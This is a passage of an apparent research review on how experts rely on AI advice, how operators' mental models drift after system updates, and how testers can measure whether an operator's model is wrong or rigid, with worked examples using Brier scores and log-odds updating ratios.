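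The difference in weights may be exaggerated, though. When the AI's prediction and the expert's estimate are close together, it is hard to tell statistically which of them the final answer followed. The researchers also selected the two sets of cases differently, since they required the AI to be wrong in the same direction as the expert only when its advice was close. The third row gives a simpler measure:

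reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

An expert who first estimates 30%, sees the AI give 50% and then answers 42% has moved 12 points and stopped 8 points short of the AI, which gives a reliance of 12 ÷ (8 + 12) = 0.6. The gap between the two columns is small on this measure. But the measure ignores direction, so an expert who moves away from the AI's 50%, from 30% to 20%, still gets 0.25.

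Even a fair-minded expert might discount advice that is far from their own careful estimate, since the gap suggests that the AI is wrong. It may also be reasonable for experts to become more confident when the AI agrees with them. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people who diagnose themselves with AI, cites an experiment in which agreeing advice raised people's certainty more than other advice did. Once people accepted the advice, they used it in much the same way whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or from their peers. The pathology results therefore show that experts keep the errors they share with the AI and become more confident in them, but are weaker evidence that the experts treated conflicting advice unfairly.

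### Psychologists and police officers

Participants in two other experiments showed a clearer preference for AI advice that agreed with them. In Bashkirova and Krpan's (2024) *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, mental health professionals and psychology students read descriptions of patients, made a preliminary diagnosis, and then saw a recommendation from a mock AI. They trusted the recommendation more and were more inclined to accept it when it matched their diagnosis. Those who claimed more expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own view. Claimed expertise differs from years of practice and may partly reflect self-confidence.

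In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers on three invented crimes: a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. The officers had to choose where to go to help close off the area, and a mock AI predicted the offenders' escape routes. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when they fitted their professional judgement. Explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust.

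Both sets of researchers concluded that professionals show confirmation bias rather than blind trust in AI. Their results rule out blind trust but are less conclusive about bias, because a psychologist or officer with good judgement should also find conflicting advice less believable. Agarwal and colleagues came closest to measuring whether professionals gave advice the right weight, by comparing radiologists' estimates with what the available evidence justified.

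### What decides which mistake an expert makes

An expert who always weighs AI advice the same way can seem too trusting in one case and too stubborn in another. Suppose a pathologist always moves halfway from their first estimate to the AI's prediction. On one image, the truth is 18%, the pathologist first estimates 20%, and the AI predicts 40%. The final answer is 30%, which is on the wrong side of the 25% line and looks like automation bias. On another image, the truth is 35%, the pathologist first estimates 10%, and the AI predicts 36%. The final answer is 23%, which is again on the wrong side of the line, but this time the pathologist seems to have clung to a wrong view.

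*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment with two AI models in which physicians also relied too much on wrong answers and too little on right ones. With the weaker model, physicians gave their highest reliance ranking to a wrong answer 67 times and a lower ranking to a right answer 37 times. These physicians had trouble telling good answers from bad ones, so it would be misleading to call them either too trusting or too sceptical.

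How much experts rely on AI advice seems to depend partly on how confident they are beforehand. Rosbach and colleagues found that pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied slightly less on the AI, although the result was borderline statistically significant. They also cite work by Lee and Moray in which people used automation when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. More confident experts are therefore more likely to ignore good advice, but also less likely to accept bad advice.

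Experts rely more on AI under time pressure. The pathologists' reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under the countdown. Harmful changes were no more common, but the average error in those cases grew from 19 to 28 percentage points, with only 19 cases in each condition. Time pressure also seemed to weaken the pathologists' preference for advice close to their own estimate. Rosbach and colleagues had predicted the opposite. They suggest that hurried experts accept the AI's advice whether or not it agrees with them. However, a countdown on a single image only roughly reproduces the pressure of a day with too many specimens.

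Rosbach and colleagues found that participants with more experience in pathology relied less on the AI. They divided experience into four bands, from under 5 years to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 from each band to the next. This implies a difference of 0.18 between the lowest and highest bands, although only two participants were in the lowest. They also cite a 2005 study by Dreiseitl and Binder in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when a decision aid disagreed with it.

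This fits the concern that experts resist correction, but it could equally mean that experienced people are right to trust themselves. Relying less on an AI helps when its advice is wrong and hurts when it is right, and the pathologists' figure doesn't separate the two cases. Among the radiologists, neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who benefited from the AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Martin in which the radiologists who best judged their own accuracy gained the most. If that is right, test planners would learn more from comparing experts' estimates of their own accuracy with their actual accuracy than from counting their years of service.

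Experts may also worry about the consequences of disagreeing with the AI. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of AI support for medical emergencies, clinicians feared that they could lose their colleagues' trust or face legal trouble if they ignored a recommendation. One surgical trainee assumed that the developers had trained the AI on the best standard, and so expected to be afraid to go against it, but admitted having "no idea how accurate it is". Another trainee, however, thought that physicians could overrule the AI as they already overrule test results. A senior surgeon found a conflicting recommendation "discomfiting" and began "second guessing" the decision. These are individual remarks, but they suggest that an expert may follow advice without believing it.

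### Little evidence about lasting beliefs

The second half of the loop, in which agreement improves an expert's opinion of the system, has much less support than the first. The pathologists' estimates show how they used each prediction, but not whether they thought better of the AI after it had agreed with them several times. Selten and colleagues asked officers how much they trusted particular recommendations, not how often they expected the AI to be right. Their online survey also covered only three crimes, which would give an officer little chance to form a lasting mental model.

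*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) reports that people trust an AI more, and are more willing to delegate to it, when it makes decisions the way they do. The study covers decisions such as battlefield-style triage, where experts disagree and no single answer is right. In such cases, similarity to one's own priorities may be a sensible reason to trust an AI, but it is a poor reason when the question has a factual answer, such as whether a clip shows a truck.

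Experts can also come to trust a system more without making better decisions. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), retired police officers used a predictive policing AI that explained its output in text, pictures or both. The combined explanation raised their trust in the AI but did not improve their decisions, so measuring trust alone would have wrongly suggested that the explanation helped.

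Most experiments are too short to show how experts' responses to AI advice change over time. *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) argues that researchers have usually treated decision-makers as static recipients of AI advice, although using an AI can change how people think about a problem. Records from daily work cover longer periods. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examines the five years after an AI for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blockage of an artery in the lungs, was introduced in 2019. Over time, some radiologists' diagnoses moved closer to the AI's. These radiologists may have started to defer to it, or they may have learned from their patients' outcomes when it was right. Among other radiologists, disagreement with the AI fell and later rose again, perhaps because they deferred too much at first and then returned to their own judgement. Agreement rates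 cannot distinguish these explanations, because a radiologist who defers blindly and one who has learned when to trust the AI will both agree with it more often.

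## What happens when the automated system changes

An operator's mental model can be right for years and then become wrong because the system has changed. The result is mental-model drift, a growing gap between what operators expect the system to do and what it does. In experiments, people revise their opinion of an automated system after its reliability changes, but their opinion lags behind the change. An update that makes a system more accurate can even make its users perform worse. None of the participants had used the system for years before it changed, so these experiments provide little evidence about whether experts adjust more slowly than newcomers.

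### Learning reliability from outcomes

An operator who learns after each case whether the system was right can keep a running estimate of its reliability. Psychologists often describe this kind of learning with the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong, so the part in brackets measures how surprising the outcome was. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, determines how far a surprise moves the estimate. If an analyst thinks a classifier is 95% reliable and then sees it make an error, the estimate drops to about 93% at a learning rate of 0.02, and to 76% at 0.2.

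Now suppose the classifier's reliability falls from 95% to 70% and nobody tells the analyst. On average, each outcome closes a fixed fraction of the gap between the estimate and the new reliability. After n trials, the expected estimate is:

70 + 25 × (1 − learning rate)^n per cent

After 20 trials, this gives about 87% at a learning rate of 0.02 and 70% at 0.2. The slow learner still trusts the classifier far too much, while the fast learner has caught up.

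Under the delta rule, old outcomes gradually lose their influence. Two analysts who start at 95% and have the same learning rate will therefore adjust equally fast, even if one has used the classifier for ten years longer. Experienced analysts would adjust more slowly only if the learning rate fell with experience.

When an operator averages all past outcomes, each new outcome counts for less as trials accumulate. The next outcome counts for 1/51 of the average after 50 trials and 1/1,001 after 1,000 trials. The table compares the expected estimates after the same fall in reliability.

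| How the operator learns | 20 trials after the change | 50 trials after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rule, learning rate 0.2 | 70% | 70% |
| Delta rule, learning rate 0.02 | 87% | 79% |
| Average of all outcomes, 50 earlier trials | 88% | 83% |
| Average of all outcomes, 1,000 earlier trials | 95% | 94% |

The operator with 1,000 earlier trials would need another 1,500 to bring the average down to 80%, while the operator with 50 would need another 75. This arithmetic illustrates how experience could slow updating, but it is not a finding about experts, and the available evidence suggests that few people learn this way.

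### Slow and fast learning together

Strickland and colleagues (2024) compared several accounts of how people learn a system's reliability. They reanalysed three experiments in which 240 students classified vessels on a maritime display with the help of automated advice. After each vessel, the students found out whether the advice had been right and estimated the chance that the next advice would be right. In most conditions, the reliability of the advice changed without warning. In one, it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels. The students' estimates followed these changes with a lag and never fully caught up.

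A delta rule with two learning rates fitted the estimates best in seven of the eight conditions. In this model, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one and normally relies on the slow one. When recent outcomes make the two differ enough, the person switches to the fast one. An occasional error therefore has little effect, but a run of errors can change the person's opinion quickly.

A model that gave every past outcome equal weight, as the averaging operator does, fitted the students' answers poorly. It was the best fit for at most 9% of the students in any condition whose answers clearly favoured one model. But these students had seen no more than 160 outcomes. Strickland and colleagues suggest that after extensive use, experts may become so confident that they stop revising their estimate until something notable happens, but their experiments could not test this.

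Some people with little experience also appear to stop revising their expectations. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which another 240 people used AI help with grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 30 trials, participants saw whether the AI had been right and reported how accurate they expected it to be. On average, they changed their estimates about half as much as Bayes' rule would justify. But they left 67% of their estimates unchanged, and changed the rest by about as much as the rule would justify.

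Participants who never changed their answer had seen outcomes just as surprising as everyone else's. By the end of a task, their estimates were off by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others. Biswas and colleagues warn that these participants may have changed their beliefs without changing their answers, since people may round or not bother to report a small change. The system was also not updated during the experiment, so the results show how people learn about a system but not how they unlearn an old version.

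### When slow updating is right

A low learning rate is a fault only if the system changes. While reliability stays at 95%, errors still occur by chance, and a fast learner reacts to each one. The fast learner's estimate will typically be off by about 7 percentage points, compared with about 2 for a slow learner. Suppose an analyst checks every label by hand whenever the estimate is below 80%. At a learning rate of 0.2, a single error lowers the estimate from 95% to 76%, so the analyst will often check labels unnecessarily.

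Even a cluster of errors may not show that a system has become less reliable. A classifier that is 95% reliable makes at least two errors in ten clips about 9% of the time, while one that is 70% reliable does so about 85% of the time. If there was a 1% chance beforehand that the classifier's reliability had fallen from 95% to 70%, Bayes' rule raises that chance to about 9% after such a cluster. An experienced analyst who treats the errors as bad luck will usually be right, although a colleague who has just seen two mistakes may think the analyst is being stubborn.

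How quickly an operator should learn from new outcomes depends on how often the system changes and how much each outcome reveals. Learning slowly makes sense in a plant that has run the same controller for twenty years, but it is dangerous when the software changes every month or the system may come under attack. Strickland and colleagues point out that an operator who gives more weight to recent outcomes could respond quickly to a cyberattack that made a dependable system unreliable.

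### A more accurate system and a worse team

So far, the operator has had to learn only the system's overall reliability. Operators also learn where the system makes errors, and an update can change where errors occur even as it reduces their number. Suppose an analyst knows that a video classifier does well by day and badly at night. The analyst accepts every daytime label and corrects every wrong label at night. Then an update greatly improves the classifier at night and makes it slightly worse by day.

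| | Clips | Right before the update | Right after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, day | 800 | 760 (95%) | 720 (90%) |
| Classifier, night | 200 | 120 (60%) | 180 (90%) |
| Classifier, all clips | 1,000 | 880 (88%) | 900 (90%) |
| Analyst and classifier together | 1,000 | 960 (96%) | 920 (92%) |

The classifier makes fewer errors than before, but the number that get past the analyst doubles from 40 to 80. An analyst who tracked overall accuracy perfectly would see it rise from 88% to 90% and would have no reason to look for a problem.

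In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues produced this kind of loss in an online game. Players judged whether box-like objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also get the right answer without Marvin, but then earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting all its advice would earn nothing on average. To make money, players had to learn when Marvin was wrong, for example on blue squares.

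Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%. For some players the update only removed errors, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. For others it also introduced new errors. The first group did better than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, but the second did worse, despite having a more accurate assistant. Their performance stabilized again as they learned the new pattern. One reason to retest operators soon after an update is that a later test could miss the most dangerous period.

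The correct answers in the game were random, so nobody could become good at judging the objects. This let the researchers study experience with the system separately from experience in the domain. But that experience covered just 75 objects, and the penalty for misplaced trust was heavy. The result shows that a formerly accurate mental model can do harm after an update, but not that years of use make the harm greater or longer-lasting.

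Bansal and colleagues also proposed a way to measure how disruptive an update is:

compatibility score = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors, but an update with a high score can still cause a serious problem. In one of their examples, a doctor uses an AI that predicts which patients will return to hospital after discharge, and learns over a year to trust it on elderly patients. An update then raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but the new version makes errors on elderly patients.

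Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are elderly, and that all 20 of the new version's errors are on elderly patients whom the old version got right. The compatibility score is 930 ÷ 950, or 98%, but the AI is now wrong about one in ten elderly patients, the group for whom the doctor has stopped questioning it. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define compatibility with a particular user, which covers only the cases where that user trusts the system.

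Ordinary retraining does not guarantee compatibility. When Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, the second was more accurate at predicting deaths in hospital. With one common method, however, the second was right on only 40% of the cases that the first had got right. Penalizing new errors during training made updates more compatible. The first improvements in compatibility reduced accuracy only a little, but reaching high compatibility could reduce it a lot.

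The same problem affects updates to language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls a question a "negative flip" when the old version answered it correctly and the new one gets it wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's right answers that turn wrong, or 1 minus the compatibility score. The study found no single signal that predicts these flips for every update, so developers may be unable to reliably tell users which answers to recheck.

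### Changes with and without an announcement

An announcement should make operators quicker to doubt their old estimate of a system's reliability. The earlier classifier made at least two errors in ten clips. If its developers had just announced an update, and three in ten such updates cut reliability to 70%, those errors would raise the chance that reliability had fallen to 81%, compared with 9% without the announcement, so an operator who still blamed bad luck would probably be wrong.

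But users who know that an update has changed a system's behaviour may still be unable to understand how or why. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, calls this problem update opacity. Suppose a doctor enters the same symptoms and history for two patients, one before an update and one after, and gets two different diagnoses. The newer diagnosis may not be better, and the doctor cannot find out why the two differ. A doctor who works at two hospitals can face the same problem in a single day if each hospital updates its copy of the system separately.

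Hatherley argues, on philosophical rather than experimental grounds, that the problem is worst for users who know the old version well and feel confident in it. The bridge and tax studies give this some indirect support, since well-practised rules interfered with new rules or new lessons, but neither study involved automation.

People can also misjudge an update even after a clear warning. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 non-experts corrected a software agent as it collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each round of corrections, the researchers offered most participants a choice between the old agent and an updated one. They told participants that an update could make the agent better or worse, and showed them both versions side by side.

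When the update had made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, participants who watched the two versions on the board they had just corrected chose the better version only 42% of the time. Those who watched them on the board where the versions' scores differed most chose correctly 73% of the time. Solomon and colleagues attribute the difference partly to a tendency to assume that an update is an improvement. But an update could help on the corrected board and do harm elsewhere, so some participants may have judged correctly from the little they saw. Unlike most operators, the participants had also made the corrections themselves, which gave them a reason to expect improvement.

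Companies may also announce a change without mentioning its most important effect. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) tracked how chatbots scored political actions and proposals when the prompts stayed the same. In late September 2026, Mistral moved the researchers' account to a new interface. The chatbot's average score for presidential actions then fell in one step from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence from 4.05 to 2.92. Mistral announced the move in its release notes, but the most visible sign of it in the interface was a new name for the incognito mode. The shift is not a loss of accuracy, because these questions have no agreed right answers, but users who had learned what to expect of the chatbot would have had little warning that its judgements had become more cautious.

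Sometimes the software stays the same but its surroundings change, so there is no update to announce. Hatherley gives the example of a hospital whose new records software sends the same information to a diagnostic AI in a different format. The hospital's patients may also change, for instance when wealthier people move into the area. Either change can make the AI less accurate, and its developers may know no more about the loss of accuracy than the doctor does.

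### How users of language models respond to a new version

In *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026) analysed logs of about 140,000 chat sessions from 7,955 users outside the laboratory. The users settled on a few ways of phrasing their requests, usually within three to five sessions, and kept to them. But when 246 users moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became more varied again, much as it had been when they started. This suggests that a visible change of system can prompt people to drop a settled habit and explore.

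These users knowingly chose to try a different model, unlike someone whose system changes overnight. Zhu and colleagues compared the last GPT-3.5 sessions with one another, and then with the first GPT-4 sessions. The second comparison covers a longer period, so phrasing might have differed more even without a new model. People can also change how they ask questions without changing their beliefs about which answers to trust.

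When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model in 2025, users had less choice. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) studied 668,063 Reddit posts about chatbots and found a backlash after that change and a recovery around the release of GPT-5.1. Zhu and colleagues mention users' complaints that their usual ways of prompting no longer worked as well. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026) found that unhappy users of another chatbot often compared the new version with earlier ones in their app-store reviews.

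People clearly notice some updates and judge them by what they were used to. But complaints are a poor guide to whether users' mental models are out of date. Users can dislike a change that they understand perfectly, and they may never post about the most dangerous changes. The analyst whose classifier got slightly worse by day, for example, might have nothing to complain about.

### A true warning taken for a false alarm

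CDAO's guidance gives a hypothetical example of an outdated mental model that leads to too little trust. An operator who trained on an old threat-warning system mistakes a true warning for a false alarm, an error that a sensible operator could make.

Suppose a threat occurs in one hour out of every 1,000, and both the old and the new system detect 99% of threats. The old system gives a false alarm in 5% of the hours without a threat, and the new one in 0.1%. Only about 2% of the old system's warnings are real, compared with about 50% of the new system's. An operator who correctly learned to doubt the old system's warnings would be badly wrong to doubt the new system's as much.

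Experience would correct the operator's belief very slowly. At a learning rate of 0.02, an operator who starts out believing that 2% of warnings are real would, after 20 warnings, believe that about 18% are. The new system gives only about two warnings per 1,000 hours, so 20 warnings would take roughly 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work. By removing most of the false alarms, the update also removed most of the operator's chances to learn that warnings now deserve attention. Even this estimate assumes that the operator finds out whether each warning was real, which may not happen if the operator dismisses a warning and nothing follows.

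The operator does have one early clue, which is how rarely the new system gives warnings. The old system gave about two in a 40-hour week, whereas the new one gives about one every three months. Fewer threats could not explain this drop, because nearly all the old warnings were false. An operator who thought it through could work out within weeks that false alarms had become much rarer, and that the next warning would deserve more attention than the old ones.

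An operator who misses this clue is not necessarily inflexible, because nobody has told them about the new false-alarm rate and they have seen few warnings.

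## How to measure whether an operator's model is wrong or rigid

To assess an operator's mental model, a tester needs to find out whether it predicts what the system does now and whether the operator changes it when evidence contradicts it. An operator can fail either test while passing the other. An analyst who wrongly thinks a classifier handles buses well at night may drop the belief after the first few mistakes. A colleague who rightly distrusts the night labels may go on distrusting them for a year after the developers fix the fault. Before the fix, the colleague's predictions would have been correct, so testing them would not have revealed the rigidity.

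Testers can find out whether an operator's model is wrong by asking what the operator knows and expects. To find out whether the model is rigid, they have to give the operator evidence against a belief and see whether the operator revises it.

### Knowledge tests and interviews

*Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (2026) divides researchers' questions about mental models into three types: questions of fact, questions about what the system will do, and open questions that people answer in their own words. For the Boeing 737's autothrottle, a researcher could ask a pilot at what speed it stops moving the thrust levers during take-off, or what the levers will do if the pilot pulls them back at 40 knots and lets go. The researcher could also ask the pilot to explain how the autothrottle behaves during take-off.

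People can do well on one type of question and badly on another. In Sarter and Woods's experiment, three pilots remembered to disconnect the autothrottle only when the researchers asked about it directly. They would have passed a question of fact, even though the knowledge did not come to mind when they needed it. Another pilot disconnected the autothrottle at once without knowing why, and would have failed an open question.

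Interviews can uncover beliefs that the tester did not think to ask about. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, researchers typically use structured interviews or question people while they do some other task. ShadowBox Training's four topics (how a system works, how it fails, workarounds and confusions) would make a good outline for an interview. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) lists several other methods, including one in which people look for mistakes in an explanation. That method is well suited to checking for conditions that operators may have forgotten. For example, a tester could write that pressing the altitude-hold button always levels the aircraft off, and see whether pilots object that it does nothing on the glideslope.

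How people describe a system is a poor guide to how well they can predict it. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, had 60 people fly simulated surveillance missions alongside an AI-controlled aircraft. Beforehand, a third read a six-page description of the AI, a third practised with it, and a third did neither. In interviews afterwards, those who had read the description more often explained the AI by its internal workings, while those who had practised mostly described its behaviour. Yet the two groups averaged 1.85 and 1.84 correct answers, respectively, on three questions about what the AI would do.

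Sanchez and colleagues add drawings, card sorting and comprehension scales to the list of methods. The methods rest on different assumptions, so a tester should not expect an operator's interview and prediction scores to agree, or treat a gap between them as measurement error.

### Prediction tests

In a prediction test, the operator sees a case but not the system's output, and predicts what the system will do. *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022) describes a typical test. Participants saw eight inputs, four of which an AI had classified as forged and four as authentic. For each, they predicted the AI's decision, rated their confidence from 0 to 6 and wrote down their reasons. The reasons matter because people can predict a decision correctly even when their model of the system is wrong.

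The choice of cases largely determines what a prediction test can reveal. A random sample of daily work contains few cases that would expose a simplified rule. The pilot who pressed the altitude-hold button 1,000 times, for example, was on the glideslope only twice. A random sample of 50 presses would have about a 10% chance of including either occasion. Testers should therefore choose cases deliberately from three groups:

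- routine cases, which operators meet every day
- boundary cases, which lie just either side of a condition that changes the system's behaviour
- rare cases, in which a condition that is nearly always true is false

Boundary cases work best in pairs, one on each side of the boundary. A pilot who knows the full autothrottle rule will give different answers for an aborted take-off at 60 knots and one at 68, whereas a pilot who has forgotten the speed condition will give the same answer for both.

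Bowers and colleagues' quiz included a boundary case. In its automatic mode, the AI gave priority to the quarter of the map with the most unidentified targets, but only if that quarter had at least seven more than the next. The researchers asked what it would do if one quarter had six more. Only 45% of people who had read about the AI's decision rules answered correctly, compared with 47% of those who had practised and 30% of the rest. Most participants had found the AI's formulas too complicated to use during the game.

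Testers should report the three groups of cases separately. In this invented example, an analyst predicts a classifier's labels:

| Type of clip | Share of daily work | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 19 of 20 |
| Boundary | 8% | 12 of 20 |
| Rare | 2% | 4 of 20 |

The analyst scores 91% when each type of clip is weighted by how often it occurs. That figure helps estimate how often the analyst will be surprised on an ordinary day, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about four in five rare clips.

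An analyst can do well at predicting a classifier's labels without any model of how it works. If the classifier is right on 95% of clips, an analyst who correctly names the vehicle in each clip will predict about 95% of its labels. The test therefore needs plenty of clips that the classifier gets wrong. But testers should tell analysts roughly how many to expect. Otherwise, an analyst who is 95% confident in each label will look overconfident, even though that confidence would be right in daily work.

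Short tests with few possible answers are hard to interpret. At least one of Bowers and colleagues' three questions had only two options. If all three did, people who guessed would average 1.5 right answers, the same as the group that had neither read about the AI nor practised with it. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Someone who guesses has a 17% chance of getting at least seven of ten two-way questions right, but only a 2% chance of getting at least 15 of 20.

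Operators may also predict poorly because the system itself is hard to predict. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which people got worse at predicting a model's failures as the data and the model became more complicated. Some systems also respond differently to the same input from one run to the next. If a system gives its usual answer on only 80% of runs, nobody can expect to predict its answer correctly more than 80% of the time. Testers should run each case several times beforehand to find this ceiling.

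### Scoring confidence

A wrong prediction does more harm if the operator is sure of it, because a doubtful operator is more likely to check. Testers can take account of confidence by asking for a probability and calculating the Brier score, a standard measure from weather forecasting:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so lower is better.

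Suppose two analysts watch four clips of buses and give the probability that the classifier will label each one correctly:

| Clip | Label | First analyst | Squared error | Second analyst | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | right | 95% | 0.0025 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Day | right | 95% | 0.0025 | 90% | 0.01 |
| Dusk | wrong | 95% | 0.9025 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Night | wrong | 95% | 0.9025 | 20% | 0.04 |
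| Average | | | 0.45 | | 0.11 |

Both analysts expected a correct label at dusk, but the second was much less sure and so received a smaller penalty. The first analyst scored worse than someone who said 50% every time.

The Brier score also distinguishes an operator who knows how often a system fails from one who knows where it fails. The classifier in the earlier example is right on 95% of 80 clear clips and 30% of 20 murky ones, or 82 of the 100 overall. An analyst who says 82% for every clip is right about the classifier's overall reliability and scores 0.15. An analyst who says 95% for clear clips and 30% for murky ones scores 0.08. An analyst who knows only whether a clip is clear or murky can't expect to do better than that, so 0.08 is a fairer target than zero.

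### Asking how predictable a system feels

Questionnaires take less work than prediction tests because testers don't have to assemble cases or run the system on them. But CDAO, in its guidance, judged existing mental-model questionnaires poorly suited to military testing. There is still no standard way to build one. *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, from September 2026, notes that existing questionnaires differ widely in their questions and scoring and depend heavily on context, and its authors knew of no shared guidelines.

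*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026), published after CDAO's guidance, develops and validates a scale of six statements about how predictable a system seems, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior". People rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The statements are general enough for almost any system. 200 online workers gave higher ratings to versions of a made-up shape classifier that the researchers had designed to be more predictable.

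However, the ratings did not show who could predict a system. In a second study, another 200 online workers saw how a simple program classified 20 short restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program made systematic mistakes, such as classifying "Wasn't good..." as positive. Participants then predicted how it would classify new sentences. The correlation between their ratings and their accuracy was only 0.05.

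When Schuff and colleagues added random noise to the program, people's predictions got worse but their ratings did not fall. Coloured-text explanations produced higher ratings than bar charts with the same information, but did not make people's predictions more accurate. However, in a statistical model that allowed for curved relationships and other factors, higher ratings were associated with moderately better predictions, and greater trust with worse ones.

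Schuff and colleagues suspect that participants felt they understood the program because they relied on their own sense of whether a sentence was positive. They had no such knowledge to use with the abstract shapes. Experts could be particularly prone to this mistake because they know the domain well, but the researchers tested online workers who were new to the program. For now, the scale is best used alongside a prediction test, so that the results can identify operators who find a system very predictable but predict it badly, since they are unlikely to ask for help.

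### Tasks that reveal rigidity

One way to test for rigidity is to change the system without telling the operator and count the trials until they notice. In a simulator, an analyst might predict whether a classifier will label each clip correctly, and learn the result before moving to the next. Halfway through, the classifier starts to make more mistakes on night clips. The tester decides in advance what counts as noticing, such as the analyst saying that something has changed, or predicting an error on three night clips in a row.

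The analyst needs feedback for this to be a fair test of rigidity, which the students in the letter task did not get.

The count also needs a benchmark. Suppose the classifier's reliability at night falls from 95% to 70%, and the analyst initially thinks there is a 1% chance of such a change. Someone who followed Bayes' rule would need roughly 15 night clips to think a change more likely than not, so an analyst who takes 15 is not slow. If the classifier instead began to call every bus a truck, two night-time buses would be enough. Testers should also include some sessions in which nothing changes, to identify analysts who spot real changes quickly only because they suspect one every ten clips.

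A different task, modeled on the chess positions with and without the smothered mate, can show whether a familiar interpretation is keeping operators from a better one. Suppose refinery operators see a tank's level falling and little flow at the inlet. This looks like a pump failure, which they have dealt with many times, but the real cause is a blocked pipe. In one version of the exercise, operators must open a separate page to learn that the pump is running normally. In the control version, the main display shows this, which rules out the familiar explanation without pointing to the blockage.

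Suppose 8 of 20 operators find the blockage in the first version and 17 of another 20 find it in the control version. Most operators evidently know enough to find it, but the familiar explanation got in the way. If only 8 found it in each version, those who missed it more likely did not know what a blockage looks like. Each operator should do only one version, because anyone who has found the blockage once will look for it next time.

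Testers can also record which evidence operators open. In *Alterfactual Explanations*, participants had to press a button to see each explanation, so the researchers knew who had looked at it. In the refinery exercise, the tester would check whether operators opened the page showing the pump's speed, which distinguishes a failed pump from a blocked pipe. An operator who opens several pages about the pump is not necessarily biased, since checking a suspected fault is often the quickest way to rule it out. Hiding information behind buttons may also change what operators do, because someone who would glance at a gauge on the wall may not bother to open a page for it.

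### An updating ratio

The most direct way to test for rigidity is to ask operators how confident they are before and after they see contrary evidence. Testers then need to compare the change with what the evidence justified. One possible measure is an updating ratio:

updating ratio = observed change in log-odds ÷ change in log-odds that the evidence warrants

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They suit this purpose because a given piece of evidence should move them by the same amount whatever the operator believed beforehand, which is not true of percentages.

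Take an operator whose confidence in a diagnosis falls from 95% to 93% after a reading that should have lowered it to 83%:

- observed change: ln(93/7) − ln(95/5) = 2.587 − 2.944 = −0.357
- warranted change: ln(83/17) − ln(95/5) = 1.586 − 2.944 = −1.358
- updating ratio: −0.357 ÷ −1.358 = 0.26

The operator's confidence changed by about a quarter as much as the evidence warranted, a ratio of about 0.25. A ratio of 1 would mean the right amount of change, 0 no change, and more than 1 an overreaction. A negative ratio would mean that the operator became more confident after evidence against the diagnosis.

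A low ratio for contrary evidence does not by itself show confirmation bias, because people often give all evidence too little weight. *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning* reports strong evidence that individuals depart from Bayes' rule by underweighting what they knew before, the new evidence or both. Testers therefore need to compare the ratio for contrary evidence with the ratio for equally strong favourable evidence. In this example, both operators start at 70%, and each reading is four times as likely under one explanation as under the other:

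| | After a favourable reading | After a contrary reading | Ratio, favourable | Ratio, contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted by the evidence | 90% | 37% | 1 | 1 |
| Slow operator | 77% | 62% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Biased operator | 90% | 62% | 0.97 | 0.26 |

The two operators respond identically to the contrary reading, so only their responses to the favourable reading show that one is cautious about all evidence and the other favours evidence that supports what they already believe.

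The warranted change in confidence depends on the source's reliability, which operators may misjudge. Testers should ask operators how reliable they think the source is before the exercise, since an operator who has just seen an unwelcome reading may call the gauge unreliable. The operator in the earlier example thought a gauge much less reliable than it was. If that operator's confidence falls from 95% to 93%, the ratio of actual to warranted change is 0.26 using the gauge's true reliability, but about 1.06 using the reliability the operator believes it has.

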